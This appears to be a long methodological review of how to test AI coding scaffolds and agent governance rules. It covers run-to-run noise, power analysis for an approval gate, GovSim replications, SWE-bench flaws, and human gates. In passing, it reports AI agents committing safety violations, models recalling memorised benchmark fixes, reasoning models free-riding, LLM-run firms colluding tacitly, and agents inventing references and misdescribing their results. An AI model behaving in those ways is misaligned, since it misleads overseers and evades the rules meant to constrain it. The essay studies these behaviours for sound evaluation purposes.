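| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 11 | 15, 13 | 11, 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 14 of 44 | 17, 18 | 19 of 43, 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 22 | 21, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18, 18 | 20, 18 | 22, 19 |
| HY4-Preview | 21, 24 | 26, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27, 27 | 21, 20 | 24, 23 |
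| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 |

Each scaffold comes first on two of the models, and two scaffolds tie for first on the seventh. The results for HY4-Preview show why the reruns were useful. In the first run, mini-SWE-agent beat OpenCode by five tasks, or 11 points, but in the second all three scaffolds passed 24 tasks. Averaged over the seven models, no two scaffolds differ by more than 1.5 points, and the 95% intervals rule out an average gap above 5 points.

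Liu and Han then counted the tasks whose outcome changed from pass to fail or the reverse. On the hard set, a rerun changed 13% of outcomes at the median. Swapping the scaffold also changed 13%, and swapping the model changed 26%. On the larger set, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a rerun changed between 6% and 8% of outcomes, and a scaffold swap changed between 7% and 8%.

These percentages also explain why small task sets are so noisy. A task that an agent solves with probability p changes its outcome between two runs with probability 2p(1 − p), and it adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the number solved. So if a rerun changes a share f of n independent tasks, the standard deviation of one run's score is

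√(f / 2n).

With 13% of 45 tasks changing, that is about 3.8 points. With 7% of 445 tasks, it is about 0.9.

Even if two scaffolds solve the same number of tasks, one might reliably solve certain tasks that the other fails. Liu and Han checked for this with the two Qwen models. In 12 cases, only one of two scaffolds solved a task in each of the two runs. It was the same scaffold both times in 5 cases and a different one in the other 7, about what chance would give. The agents also edited much the same files after a scaffold swap as after a rerun.

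The larger set had enough tasks to put limits on the differences. Four models ran on it, which gives twelve pairwise comparisons of scaffolds. In eight of the twelve, the 90% interval lies entirely within 5 points of zero. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent are within 2 points of each other, but that limit applies only to the average. The 5-point limit is the relevant one for a buyer who uses a single model.

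A single run on several hundred tasks can still mislead. In the first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode were 0.2 points apart. In the second, OpenCode led by 3.4 points, with p = 0.024 after correction for testing three pairs. Over both runs, the lead was 1.8 points and no longer significant. A team that had done only the second run could have published a significant difference in good faith.

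That calls for some caution about Liu and Han's own results, because they ran many combinations of model and scaffold only once. On the larger set, they ran only DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash twice in every scaffold. They ran Claude Opus 5.5 there once per scaffold, and the comparison covers the 391 tasks that all three scaffolds completed. They also tested spreadsheet editing and data analysis, each with only one model, and found similar results. On the data-analysis tasks, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next.

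### Where the scaffold made a difference

With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode scored 7.9 points below Claude Code and 9.2 below mini-SWE-agent. The likely cause is a limit on the length of a single response. When a response is cut off at the limit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue and OpenCode does not. OpenCode lost 33 tasks after a response was cut off, and Claude Code lost one.

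Liu and Han tested this explanation by raising OpenCode's limit on the 73 affected tasks. It then passed 99 of 146 attempts, compared with 86 under the old limit (p = 0.076). This result is consistent with the explanation but not conclusive. Because OpenCode's time limit had been shorter than Claude Code's, they also reran it on the hard tasks with more time, and it passed about as many as before.

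With another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode passed 27 of the 45 hard tasks in both runs, while mini-SWE-agent passed 21 and 20. OpenCode's lead was 14 percentage points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 23. This figure is probably too high, because it is the largest of 21 differences on a small set, and the largest of many noisy estimates tends to overstate the true effect. On the larger set, the two scaffolds were less than 2 points apart with this model.

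A company choosing a coding agent should therefore test candidates on the model it plans to use. It should also look at how the failures happened, since a response limit is easy to change once someone notices it.

### What the scaffolds cost

On some models, the scaffolds differed more in cost than in success rate. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, Claude Code cost 3.2 times as much per attempt as OpenCode in the first run and 4.0 times as much in the second. A solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. Claude Code passed 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode passed 36, a difference well within the noise.

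Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every call, compared with 7,000 for OpenCode and 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But the scaffold that sends the fewest of these tokens isn't always the cheapest. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps per task, compared with 104 for Claude Code, re-sent a growing history at each step, and used the most tokens overall. With Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more than the cheapest.

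Token use also varied markedly in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026), which compared one model, Kimi-K3, in five scaffolds. Several of the scaffolds started tasks in the wrong Python environment, which led to import errors and repeated retries. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimated from list prices that the same job on the same model cost $0.08 in one scaffold and $1.86 in another, mainly because the provider charged less for input it had already stored. Testing a scaffold for cost may take far fewer runs than testing it for success, because the differences can be much larger than the noise.

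### Comparing task by task

Researchers who test two scaffolds on the same tasks should compare the results task by task. Some tasks are easy for every agent and some are impossible, and this paired comparison removes that variation in difficulty.

In Liu and Han's results for Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code passed 372 of the 391 tasks and mini-SWE-agent passed 364. The two had the same outcome on 377 tasks, so those tasks give no reason to prefer either. The other 14 tasks were discordant, meaning that one scaffold passed and the other failed. Claude Code passed 11 of them and mini-SWE-agent passed 3.

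McNemar's exact test treats each discordant task as a fair coin toss, as it would be if the scaffolds were equally good. The chance of 11 or more heads in 14 tosses is 470/16,384, or 2.9%. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result the other way gives p = 0.057. A test that ignored the pairing and treated 372 and 364 as results from separate sets of tasks would give about 0.22. Pairing made the test much more sensitive without requiring more data, but the result is still not significant at the 5% level, and correcting for the three pairs of scaffolds raises the p-value to 0.17.

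The test also shows when an experiment has too few discordant tasks to give a significant result. Five that all favour one scaffold give p = 0.0625, so at least six are needed. Two runs typically disagree on about six of the 45 hard tasks. Liu and Han calculate that at this rate the set could not provide an 80% chance of detecting any difference, however large.

McNemar's test assumes that chance affects each task separately. If something affects a whole run, such as an overloaded server or an unannounced update to the model, the results of many tasks shift together and the p-value will be too small. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example where a test with one run per side correctly described those two runs but could not establish that the methods differed. Repeating the runs on different days would reveal much of this variation.

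Some teams save money by rerunning only the baseline. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) estimated the noise from three runs of each baseline and ran 15 of the modified agents only once. This works if the modified agents are as noisy as their baselines, which the researchers checked by running nine other modified agents three times each. But three runs estimate the noise very roughly. If scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half the estimate to six times it.

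### How many episodes the approval gate needs

The approval-gate team counted 12 unsafe episodes in 100 without the gate and 8 in 100 with it. Treating the 200 episodes as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 100 + 0.08 × 0.92 / 100) ≈ 0.042,

or 4.2 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, about 8 points. The estimated reduction is therefore 4 points, with an interval from a 4-point increase in unsafe episodes to a 12-point reduction. The gate might prevent nearly every violation, and it might also make matters slightly worse.

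To find how many episodes would settle the question, the team needs the false-positive rate it will accept, the probability of detecting a real effect (the power), and the size of the effect. For a 5% two-sided test with 80% power, the number per arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 12% and 8%, the bracketed term is 0.1056 + 0.0736 = 0.1792, and the squared difference is 0.0016. This gives about 880 episodes per arm. To detect a reduction half as large, the team would need roughly four times as many episodes.

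With 100 episodes per arm, the team had about a 16% chance of detecting a real fall from 12% to 8%. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that an experiment has a stated chance of detecting, usually 80%. Here, it is a fall from 12% to roughly 2%. If nobody expects the gate to work that well, the team should not run the experiment at that size.

The team's registered plan pairs the arms by task, which reduces the number of tasks needed if the same tasks tend to lead to violations in both arms. In the best case, every task that led to a violation with the gate also led to one without it, and the team needs about 190 tasks by the formula for paired data. If the overlap is no greater than chance, it still needs about 880. The agent's behaviour varies between runs, so the best case is unlikely, and the team should estimate the overlap from a pilot. Pairing doesn't make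 the existing difference of 12 violations against 8 significant, because McNemar's test would give a p-value between 0.125 and 0.50, depending on the overlap.

The same calculation applies to scaffolds, with whole runs in place of episodes. At a standard deviation of 1.5 points, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36. On the single flight-delay task, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that telling two scaffolds apart would take between 39 and 113 runs of each. When they compared two configurations on the same model by averaging three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

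A real difference may not show up in a single run. In the same experiment, switching to a larger model raised the average by seven standard errors, yet the smaller model would have scored higher in 28% of comparisons between single runs of each.

### Episodes that resemble each other

The 880 episodes have to be independent. If the team runs 100 tasks about nine times each, it has enough episodes, but they aren't independent because attempts at the same task tend to turn out alike. Statisticians call each group of related attempts a cluster.

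In Miller's example, the reading benchmark DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model's answers about the same passage tend to be right or wrong together. The usual formula gave a standard error of 0.44, while one that allows for these clusters gave 1.34. Agent benchmarks also have clusters, since SWE-bench Verified takes many tasks from the same software project. Liu and Han treated tasks as independent, so their intervals are somewhat too narrow if a scaffold suits a whole project.

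Repeating tasks helps up to a point. Miller separates the variation between tasks from the randomness in each attempt, and repeats reduce only the randomness. In his example with 198 questions, going from one attempt per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. By the same formula, unlimited attempts would not bring it below about 6.6. To detect a smaller effect, the team has to write more tasks.

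Ignoring these problems makes results look more certain than they are. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. Teams that don't want to write their own statistical code can use software such as the Python library in *evalci* (2026), which handles power analysis, clustered data and corrections for multiple comparisons.

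### Showing that a difference is small

The approval-gate result is not significant, but its interval includes a 12-point reduction, so it isn't evidence that the gate has no effect. If a non-significant result counted as evidence of equality, a team could make any two scaffolds appear equal by running too few tasks.

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that there is no difference, whereas an equivalence test starts from the assumption that there is one large enough to matter. Before collecting data, the researchers choose a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. They reject the assumption that the true difference is at least that large if a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin, each with a 5% error rate.

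Four of Liu and Han's comparisons on the larger set show how the outcomes differ, using a margin of 5 points.

| Comparison and model | Difference in points | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code minus OpenCode, Qwen3.8-27B | +7.9 | +4.8 to +10.9 | There is a difference, and it may well matter. |
| Claude Code minus OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | −0.2 | −1.8 to +1.4 | Any difference is small. |
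| mini-SWE-agent minus OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | −1.8 | −3.2 to −0.4 | There may be a difference, but it is small. |
| Claude Code minus OpenCode, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +2.9 | −0.3 to +6.1 | The data do not settle it. |

An ordinary significance test would label both the second and fourth rows "no significant difference", but only the second gives reason to think the two scaffolds perform alike.

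The margin needs to be fixed in advance, because anyone who has seen the interval can choose a margin just wide enough to contain it. Liu and Han began with a margin of 10 points and tightened it to 5 after running the larger set. They disclose this, and the change made their claim harder to support, but they chose 5 because it was about the smallest difference their task set could detect. Ideally the margin would depend on what matters to users, such as how many extra failures would cancel out a saving in cost.

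The approval-gate team needs a test of this kind for its other outcome, finished tasks, because a gate could prevent violations by stopping the agent from working. The team might want to show that the gate lowers the completion rate by less than 5 points. Only a drop matters here, so the team can use the one-sided version, called a non-inferiority test. If the agent really finishes 80% of its tasks in both arms, the team needs about 790 independent episodes per arm to have an 80% chance of showing that any drop is smaller than 5 points. With 100 per arm, it would probably find no significant drop, but the company would still know almost nothing about how much the gate reduces finished work.

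## What counts as a replication when models and benchmarks change

Suppose the approval-gate team runs enough episodes and finds a clear fall in violations, and a second team then says it has replicated the result. The second team may have rerun the first team's scripts or built its own gate around a newer model. Both are worth doing, but they support different conclusions.

Researchers use "replicable" and "reproducible" in conflicting ways. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams call a finding replicable if another team gets it with the original set-up, and reproducible if the team gets it with a changed method or dataset. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) calls a study a replication only if it uses new data, which matches the usage here. It is safer to ignore the label and look at what the second team kept and what it changed.

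### Five things called replication

| What the second team does | What a success shows | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns the authors' code on the saved outputs | The published numbers follow from the data. | The paper, the code or the data contain an error or a gap. |
| Repeats the experiment on the same model | The result was probably not a lucky run. | The original was a fluke, or something changed that nobody recorded. |
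| Repeats the experiment on a newer model | The effect is not peculiar to the old model. | The original was wrong, or it was right and the new model behaves differently. |
| Rebuilds the scaffold from its description | The description contains what makes the scaffold work. | The description leaves something out, or one of the two versions has a bug. |
| Tests the same claim on other tasks | The claim holds more widely. | The claim is narrower than it sounded, or the new tasks measure something else. |

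Rerunning the code is the least ambitious kind of replication, and it still often fails. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams describe an economics journal that required authors to deposit their data, yet later researchers could replicate only 14 of 62 empirical studies published there.

Rerunning the code from an agent study normally calls the model again and produces new data, so checking the original numbers requires the original outputs. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (2026) comes with complete transcripts of every benchmark run, which will remain usable after the provider withdraws the model. Three researchers at other universities also ran the system on their own hardware, and it solved all 12 problems they tried within the expected error. But those were the 12 problems used in development, so the results show that the software works elsewhere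 but provide little evidence about the 72 tasks in the main test.

### Four studies of one simulation

The simulation GovSim has had at least three independent replications, which is unusual for agent research. Piatti, Jin and colleagues built it for *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) to test whether language-model agents can share a resource without destroying it. In the fishery version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what the others took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit, so the group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely. If the stock falls below five tons, it collapses. A run survives if the stock lasts 12 months. Two other versions, with sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same mathematics.

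Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, running each version five times. GPT-4o did best, surviving in 53% of its runs across the three versions, while small models such as Llama-3-8B emptied the lake in the first month. The researchers then tested a simple governance intervention, a rule in the prompt. In one sentence added to each agent's memory, they told it that if everyone takes more than a stated amount, the resource will shrink next month. They based the sentence on universalization, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. It lengthened survival by four months on average, excluding two combinations that already survived every month.

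*Reproducibility Study* (Silverio et al., 2026, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*) tested three claims from this work on newer, small open models, including Phi-4 and compact versions of DeepSeek-R1.

The first claim was that GovSim can be used to study and benchmark sustainable behaviour. Silverio and colleagues found that it can, though it is hard to see what result would have refuted the claim.

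The second was that only the largest and most powerful models sustain the resource. This did not hold. A 14-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, managed it.

The third claim was that universalization improves sustainability. The improvement appeared again, but Silverio and colleagues traced most of it to the number in the prompt. Prompts that gave the agents an explicit figure consistently did better than abstract ethical ones. Piatti and colleagues' prompt contained both the principle and the safe limit, so their experiment could not separate the effects of the two. Their data fit the newer explanation, since models that were better at calculating the limit also survived longer. A team that copied the moral reasoning into its agents' instructions but left out the figure could lose most of the benefit.

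On its own, the failure of the second claim would be ambiguous, because the original result might have been wrong from the start. Two other TMLR papers help settle this. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (Van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025) largely replicated the original results on model size before testing newer models. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) ran the fishery on eight of the original models, and the same ones passed and failed as in the original study. The claim was evidently true of the models of early 2024 and stopped being true as small models improved.

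The effects agree more in direction than in size. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the fishery survived, without and with the added sentence.

| Model | Piatti and colleagues, five runs | Curvo and colleagues, three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0 → 20 | 0 → 100 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0 → 100 | 0 → 100 |
| Mistral-7B | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 → 60 | 0 → 100 |
| GPT-4o | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |

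Chance could explain the large gap for Llama-3-8B. The comparison is one run out of five against three out of three, and Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p = 0.14.

Results for over-usage, a secondary measure, differ for another reason. Over-usage is the share of catches above the sustainable limit, and for Llama-3-8B without the sentence it was 21% in the original and 87% in the replication. The original figure can't come from the formula printed in the paper. With five agents and one month of survival, the formula gives a multiple of 20% for every run, but the table reports 21.43% with no variation between runs. The code probably calculated something else. Piatti and colleagues also report negotiation as 62% of the agents' dialogue in their introduction and 54% in their results. Rerunning the analysis on the saved dialogues would resolve that discrepancy in minutes,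 without a new simulation.

Curvo and colleagues also tested a mathematically equivalent version of the fishery task, in which housemates have to remove rubbish before it makes the house unlivable. Of the 11 models they tried on both, three survived every fishery run and eight survived every rubbish run. Llama-2-13B's survival time rose from one month to twelve. So even among older models, the claim that small ones cannot cooperate depended on the story in the prompt.

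A finding can reverse when it is tested on a less similar task. Van Erven and colleagues report that models trained to reason step by step do better in GovSim than general models of similar size. *Corrupted by Reasoning* found the opposite in a public-goods game, where each player gains by letting the others contribute. Free-riding was below 1% among traditional models but widespread among reasoning models. One possible explanation is that a selfish agent who thinks ahead has good reason to preserve a shared stock of fish, but may have none to contribute to a common fund.

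### What gets in the way

Piatti and colleagues published their code, prompts and exact model names, such as gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09, which is most of what a replicator could ask for. Curvo and colleagues still found outdated dependencies and setup files that did not work, which Piatti's team fixed after hearing from them. Curvo's team also found a bug in code that Piatti's team had released later for mixing models.

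A research scaffold like GovSim stays the same between papers, but commercial coding scaffolds can go through several releases in a month, and many update themselves. A replicator who installs the same product a month later may get different prompts and tools, so the original team should record the release number and keep a copy of the software if the licence allows it.

Models are harder to preserve. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that providers offer dated versions but eventually withdraw them. Anyone can keep a downloaded open model, but once a provider withdraws its model, a later team has only the original records, such as the version identifiers, access dates and software hashes that *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (2026) promises to publish.

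Cost distorts which results get checked. One 12-month simulation cost Piatti and colleagues about $5 with GPT-4o, $20 with Claude 3 Opus and $30 with GPT-4. They left Claude 3 Opus out of the universalization test to save money, and Curvo and colleagues, who paid for their own model calls, left out all the Claude models. Claude 3 Opus had the second-highest survival rate in the original study, so the missing results are for one of the strongest models, the group the second claim was about. At those prices, the missing test would have cost about $300 for five runs of each version, which is trivial for an AI company but not for students.

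Shared models can also make two studies less independent than they look. Piatti and colleagues used GPT-4-turbo to classify what the agents said, and GPT-4-turbo was also one of the models whose conversations they analysed. One of the researchers checked 100 of its labels and agreed with 72% of them. If a second team used the same classifier, it would probably repeat the same mistakes, and the two studies would agree because of those mistakes. The same problem arises when a model writes the code for an experiment on its own family. A replicator should use a different model family for at least the labelling and scoring, or have people check a larger sample.

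Private tasks prevent outsiders from repeating a test at all, though there is a good reason for keeping tasks private.

### A stable score from a faulty test

Many comparisons of scaffolds use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these issues that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

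In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions that differed in some detail. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so an agent fails if it fixes the bug but gives its function a different name. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that weren't in the description. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests cover three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

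OpenAI chose these tasks because a strong model struggled with them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. If no agent could pass those tasks without cheating, the highest possible score without cheating would be about 84%, and the best published score had reached 80.9%.

Some models pass such tasks anyway because they have seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model recalled it in its reasoning from the software's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and all three could recite original fixes or details of the task text. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 belong to the same family, which could make a ranking of the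 models by contamination unfair, but this hardly affects the basic finding because anyone can compare the recited code with the real fix.

A second team could repeatedly reproduce an 80% score on this benchmark, because the same tests would reject the same correct answers and the model would remember the same fixes. But the score would not support the conclusion people draw from it, that the agent can fix about 80% of such issues. Garcia and colleagues found a similar problem in a negotiation benchmark in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness"*. In many scenarios, a single agent scored about as well as several agents negotiating, so a good score there does not prove that the agents negotiated well.

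Faulty tests distort comparisons between scaffolds less than they distort absolute scores, since both scaffolds face the same tests. Tasks that no scaffold can pass mainly waste effort. Memorization is a bigger danger, because a scaffold that happens to remind the model of the original project could score higher without helping it program. Repeating a SWE-bench Verified result on unfamiliar tasks is therefore more useful than rerunning it on the old ones.

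OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a substitute and argued for more privately written tests. It later found serious problems in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks as well, according to *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* on the website Neuronfeed. Private tasks would reduce contamination, but they would also keep outsiders from finding faults like these. A reasonable compromise is to keep the tasks secret while they are in use, let an outside auditor inspect them, and publish them after they are retired.

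### When two studies agree

Nguyen and colleagues judge AI agents against replications by human researchers, who registered their criteria for success in advance. The usual criterion was a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. Registering it is sensible, but small studies often miss significance even when the effect is real. With 100 episodes per arm, a gate that really cuts violations from 12% to 8% would give a significant result only about 16% of the time, so most replications of that size would fail by this criterion.

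Asking whether the two confidence intervals overlap has the opposite fault. A tiny study has such a wide interval that it overlaps with almost anything. The criterion is lenient even for precise studies. If two estimates have the same standard error s, their 95% intervals overlap until the estimates are 3.92s apart, although a gap of 2.77s is already significant. It is better to calculate an interval for the gap itself,

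(d₁ − d₂) ± 1.96 × √(s₁² + s₂²),

where d₁ and d₂ are the effects in the two studies and s₁ and s₂ are their standard errors.

Neither check shows whether the effect is large enough to matter. To test that, the second team has to name a smallest effect of interest before it starts. It can then check whether the effect has the same direction, whether the interval for the gap includes zero, and whether the new study's interval lies above or below that threshold.

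Suppose the first team counts 120 violations in 1,000 episodes without the gate and 80 in 1,000 with it, a fall of 4 percentage points. The second team repeats the experiment on the same model and counts 100 violations without the gate and 76 with it, a fall of 2.4 points with a 95% confidence interval from −0.1 to 4.9. Before starting, the second team had decided that a fall of less than 2 points would not justify the reviewers' time.

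The replication fails by the usual criterion, since p = 0.06, but its effect is in the same direction as the first study's. The two estimates differ by 1.6 points, with an interval from −2.0 to 5.2, so they are compatible. The second study's interval includes values above and below 2 points, so that study alone can't show whether the gate is worth having. Pooling the two studies gives a fall of 3.2 points, with an interval from 1.4 to 5.0. Together they give stronger evidence that the gate has an effect than the first study did alone, provided that the first result wasn't published only because it was significant.

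### A newer model that needs no help

This rule fails when a model already does well without the intervention. DeepSeek-V3, which did not exist when Piatti and colleagues ran their tests, survived every run in Curvo and colleagues' fishery, with and without the added sentence. The difference in survival rates is zero, so it has no direction. The textbook interval has zero width, because the formula estimates noise from the observed rates and gives zero when both are 100%. Someone applying the rule mechanically would conclude with complete certainty that the sentence has no effect and that the original finding failed to replicate.

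Both conclusions would be wrong. Three survivals in three runs are compatible with a true survival rate from 29% to 100%. More runs would narrow that range but could not show an improvement on 100%. The rule should therefore first require that the control arm leave room for an improvement at least as large as the smallest effect of interest. If it doesn't, the study does not test whether the intervention works and can show only that this model doesn't need it on these tasks.

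The second team can then get an informative result in two ways. The first is to measure an outcome that can still improve. GPT-4o also survived every fishery run in both arms, but the added sentence raised each agent's average catch over the year by 46 tons in the original study and 45 in Curvo and colleagues' replication. This measure wouldn't help with DeepSeek-V3, which caught 119.4 of a possible 120 tons without the sentence. The second way is to use harder tasks. On the pasture, GPT-4o survived 20% of its runs without the sentence and 100% with it.

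The team should use a separate batch of control runs to decide whether a model has room to improve. If it instead drops every model that scores well in the control arm itself, some of the remaining models will have scored low by chance, and those will seem to improve even if the intervention has no effect.

When a safety measure is retested on a newer model, violations may be too rare to show whether the measure still has an effect. The model might commit none in 1,000 episodes, with or without the gate. That would be weak grounds for the company to remove the gate, because zero in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate of about 3 in 1,000, or up to 300 violations in 100,000 tasks. The old tasks may also no longer elicit violations from the new model, while other tasks still would.

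### Whether it is worth repeating tests on old models

One objection to replication is that models go out of use too quickly. By the time a second team has repeated an experiment on GPT-4-turbo, hardly anyone uses that model, and the money would have been better spent on testing a current one. This is largely right for a comparison of two scaffolds on one model. The model, both scaffolds and perhaps the benchmark will soon be out of date, so a buyer needs a new comparison more than confirmation of the old result.

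It is much weaker for governance rules, because a company that installs an approval gate will probably keep it through many changes of model. The company is then relying on a claim about models that do not exist yet, and a single test on an old model is poor support for that claim. Rules written into policy can last even longer. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams recall a 2010 economics paper that linked high public debt to slow growth. Some commentators argue that European governments used the paper to support a treaty limiting debt. A later reanalysis found missing data and calculation errors in the paper.

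A rule can also become less necessary as models change. Van Erven and colleagues found that older models gained a lot from explicit limits, while newer ones coped better when the limits were only implied. If the approval gate follows the same pattern, the company will keep paying reviewers for a shrinking benefit, and only repeating the test on the new model would reveal the decline.

Tests on old models still have some value. Without the replications on the original models, nobody could have told whether Silverio and colleagues had found an error in the GovSim paper or an improvement in small models. Researchers also keep using experimental set-ups after moving on to newer models. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* still built on GovSim in September 2026, so a fault in the simulation would affect results on models that Piatti and colleagues did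 not test.

The cheapest way to keep checking the approval gate is a standing test, in which the company runs a private set of tasks with and without the gate whenever the model or scaffold changes. If the effect disappears, the company repeats the test on the previous version while the provider still offers it. If the effect persists there, the update is the likely cause. If the effect is also missing there, the company should look for a change in its own tasks or servers, or accept that the first result was luck.

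## Testing governance rules inside agent systems

A second team might replicate the approval-gate result exactly, and the gate might still not have made the agent safer. The agent might have behaved just as well after a sentence in its prompt, or the violations that disappeared might have been harmless ones. "This rule made the agents safer" combines several claims, and each can fail while the others hold:

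1. The arms differed only in the rule, and the team knows which part of the rule had the effect.
2. The rule achieved more than an instruction would have.
3. The outcome measure does not depend on the rule itself.
4. Harm fell, and not only the behaviour that the rule forbids.
5. The team measured the effect in both arms.
6. Severe failures fell along with minor ones.
7. The agents still got their work done, and the rule kept working once they had adapted to it.

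Six studies from 2026 give a good idea of how hard it is to establish all of these.

### What the control arm lacked

In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested rules for AI agents that do social science. Their system, HLER, divides an empirical study among eight agents, which check the data, propose a question, choose a method for separating cause from correlation, run the estimates, and write and review the paper. In the constrained version, the language model only reasons and writes. Fixed code builds the dataset and runs the statistics, and a person must approve the question, the method and the final paper. In the unconstrained version, the model writes its own code and works without human approval. Both versions used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the reasoning agents they shared had identical prompts.

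The constrained and unconstrained versions each ran 25 times on each of four datasets, for 200 runs in total. Three experts judged whether each study was feasible, whether its causal reasoning was credible, and whether its text matched its results. They found a critical failure in 72% of the unconstrained runs and 16% of the constrained ones.

That comparison depends on the option to refuse a paper, which only one arm had. If the person at the final gate refused a paper because of a flaw, Zhu and colleagues counted the run as a success, since the flawed claim went no further. In one such run, the system tried to estimate how a rural health-insurance scheme affected inflammation, but the groups it compared were already diverging before the scheme began. The model's early drafts understated this problem, and the human refused the paper. In the unconstrained arm, the same study would have counted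 as a failure because nobody could stop it.

In the experts' separate ratings, 35% of the constrained runs failed on causal credibility alone. At least 19 of the 100 constrained runs therefore had a serious flaw but did not count as failures, presumably because someone withheld them. If flawed studies count as failures even when a person stopped them, the failure rate fell from 72% to 35% at best.

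The right count depends on who is using it. The 16% figure suits a journal editor, who cares about the flawed papers that arrive. A research team that pays for every run also cares about how many sound papers it gets, and a gate that refused every paper would have a failure rate of zero but yield no sound papers. A fairer control arm would have let one person read each unconstrained paper at the end and reject the bad ones. That would show whether fixed code and three gates do better than a single check. Zhu and colleagues report that the experts did not know which version they were judging, but a record that ends with a human refusal reveals the version.

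They ran an ablation, an experiment that removes components one at a time, to find out which ones mattered. It covered two of the datasets, with 20 runs for each combination. The table gives the failure rates.

| | Human gates | No gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

Fixed code lowered the failure rate by 30 percentage points (95% interval 9 to 51) and human gates by 20 points (95% interval −1 to 41), each averaged over the other component. Despite the paper's title, the evidence is stronger for the code than for human attention. The estimate for the gates also includes the benefit of counting refusals as successes.

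In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the gates and the fixed code each prevented fewer failures when the other was in place. Removing both raised failures by 50 points, while removing only the gates raised them by 15 and removing only the fixed code raised them by 25. The gates therefore prevented 25 points of failures when the model wrote its own code, but only 15 when the fixed code was in place. With 20 runs per cell, chance could easily explain that difference. Zhu and colleagues tentatively suggest the opposite from the same figures, that the two components reinforce each other.

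It is also unclear how the fixed code helps. In the larger experiment, data-processing errors, which the code should prevent, were the main fault in just one failed run of each version. The two versions differed most in invented references or facts (21 failed runs against 3) and in text that misdescribed the results (18 against 3). A team that copied the fixed code into another system would be relying on a still unexplained effect.

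### Comparing a rule with an instruction

The easiest governance rule to add is a sentence in the prompt, so a rule that takes more work has to perform better than that. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in a simulated market. Two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly decide how much of several goods to produce, and prices fall as total output rises, which economists call Cournot competition. Earlier research had found that such firms learn to divide the market, each specialising in different goods, without being told to and without being able to communicate.

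In the ungoverned regime, the firms pursued profit. In the "constitutional" regime, their prompts also banned collusion. In the institutional regime, one program looked for signs of collusion in the public market results, and another applied penalties from a published list, which also explained how a firm could return to good standing. The programs changed only the consequences of a firm's decisions.

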